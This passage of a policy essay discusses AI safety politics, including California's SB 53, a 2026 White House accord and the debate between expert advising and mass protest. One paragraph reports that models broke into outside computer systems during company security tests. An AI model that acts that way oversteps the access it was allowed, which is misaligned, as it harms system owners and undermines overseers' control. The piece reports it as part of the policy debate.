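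Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It makes large developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The bill drew on a report by an academic panel co-led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The change of messenger may have helped, as the association theory predicts. But SB 53 was also a much weaker bill, and nobody can tell whether Newsom would have signed it if EA-funded groups had written it. New York passed a similar law that December. Congress had considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

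Politicians also kept talking to the movement's most controversial figure. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders published a video of his trip to Silicon Valley, where Yudkowsky explained the danger to him. Gyges presents the meeting as a scandal and quotes Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in *Time*, which said countries should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large AI training runs. Sanders presumably decided that being seen with him was worth it. Five months after the attack on Altman's home, Senator Chris Van Hollen still called for mandatory safeguards and testing and wanted to "pump the brakes".

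The Trump administration also acted, though it did not go as far. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

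AI incidents probably did more to bring this about than advocates did. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that by the summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone could download and modify, had matched the best American models. Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to build international tools for slowing development. The petitioners had more to lose than most protesters, and officials could not dismiss them as ignorant about AI.

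| Change | Possible part played by association | Better-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | Opponents used its backers' EA ties against it | Industry lobbying; Newsom objected that it covered only the largest models |
| End of Biden's order, January 2025 | Little | The Republican platform had promised to repeal it |
| Officials drop the word "safety", 2025 | A link with the left more than with extremists | Competition with China and hopes of economic growth |
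| Conservatives' concern stays level while liberals' grows | Possible, but nobody has measured it | Party leaders took different positions |
| White House accord, 2026 | None visible, since policy moved towards the advocates | AI incidents and pressure from inside the companies |

Lobbying and association partly overlap as explanations. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, the fund that opposes AI regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. A lobbyist with that budget can make sure every legislator hears about FTX or the firebomb. But the same lobbyist could talk about China and jobs instead, so removing every embarrassing tie might change what lobbyists say more than how legislators vote.

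The hardest damage to see is the meetings that never happened. Researchers could look for it by sending legislative staff the same short policy brief, randomly attributed to a university, an EA-funded institute or a protest group. If the university got many more replies than the institute, the difference would measure the harm from association with EA. If only the protest group got few replies, staff would be reacting to its tactics and not to EA.

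### Quiet advice or mass protest

The public mostly agrees with AI safety advocates, but the advocates are divided over how to use that support. For years, most worked inside companies, government offices and think tanks. Others now want a mass movement, and each side thinks the other is wasting an opportunity.

The case for quiet advice starts with the policies of 2023 and 2024, which a small number of specialists won without a mass movement. Officials can also ask an expert how to write a testing rule, which they can't learn from a march's demands. Anton Leicht, the AI policy writer who fears association with "crackpot protesters", also expects a mass movement to adopt crude slogans and confuse the policy debate with unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with general opponents of AI would be overwhelmed by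 passionate people who understand the problem poorly. He gave the dispute over data centres' water use as an example. Annenberg's figures make this worry more pressing because they show that anger at data centres is the fastest-growing part of public opinion.

Quiet advisers can also avoid making AI a party issue. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who worked in environmental policy, wants more protest but also says AI must not become a partisan issue in the United States, as climate change did. The gap between liberals and conservatives suggests this may already be happening, although nothing shows that protesters caused it.

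Supporters of protest answer that the specialists' gains did not last. Trump cancelled Biden's order, and the EU has moved to weaken and delay its AI Act. Neither had a large group of voters ready to defend it. Advisers who work for AI companies may also improve those companies' reputations without slowing them down, and the public may reasonably wonder why anyone would help build something they think could kill everyone.

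Jain's poll is probably the best evidence for this side. When a quarter of voters expect extinction but do not treat it as a major issue, repeating the warning will achieve little. Protest may help by giving them something to do and making legislators expect to hear about it. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab cites Insulate Britain, whose road blockades annoyed the public in 2021. The group said it had failed, but Rogers's organisation credits it with putting home insulation on the agenda and drawing attention that more moderate groups could use.

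Small protests have sometimes preceded large changes in policy. Between 1996 and 1999, while activists campaigned against genetically modified crops, opposition to the crops rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. European governments then stopped approving new ones for several years. The activists had luck as well as skill, because mad cow disease had just made Europeans distrust what officials told them about food. They also had allies in government and needed only to block approvals in Europe, whereas a pause on AI would have to bind China and the United States.

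Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined popular support with lobbying in Parliament. It took 20 years to end the trade and almost 30 more to abolish slavery in most of the empire. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years cannot wait that long and so has reason to favor whatever works fastest. In 2026, a series of alarming test results worked faster than marches or private briefings.

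Specialists may have more influence in the weeks after such an incident, when officials want specific proposals and those who have them ready can get a great deal adopted. Outside pressure may matter more once news coverage fades, because companies can then let voluntary promises lapse unless somebody keeps asking about them. If one of the six companies has no outside auditor on 1 January, PauseAI can speak about it more freely than an expert who depends on the company's goodwill for access to its models.
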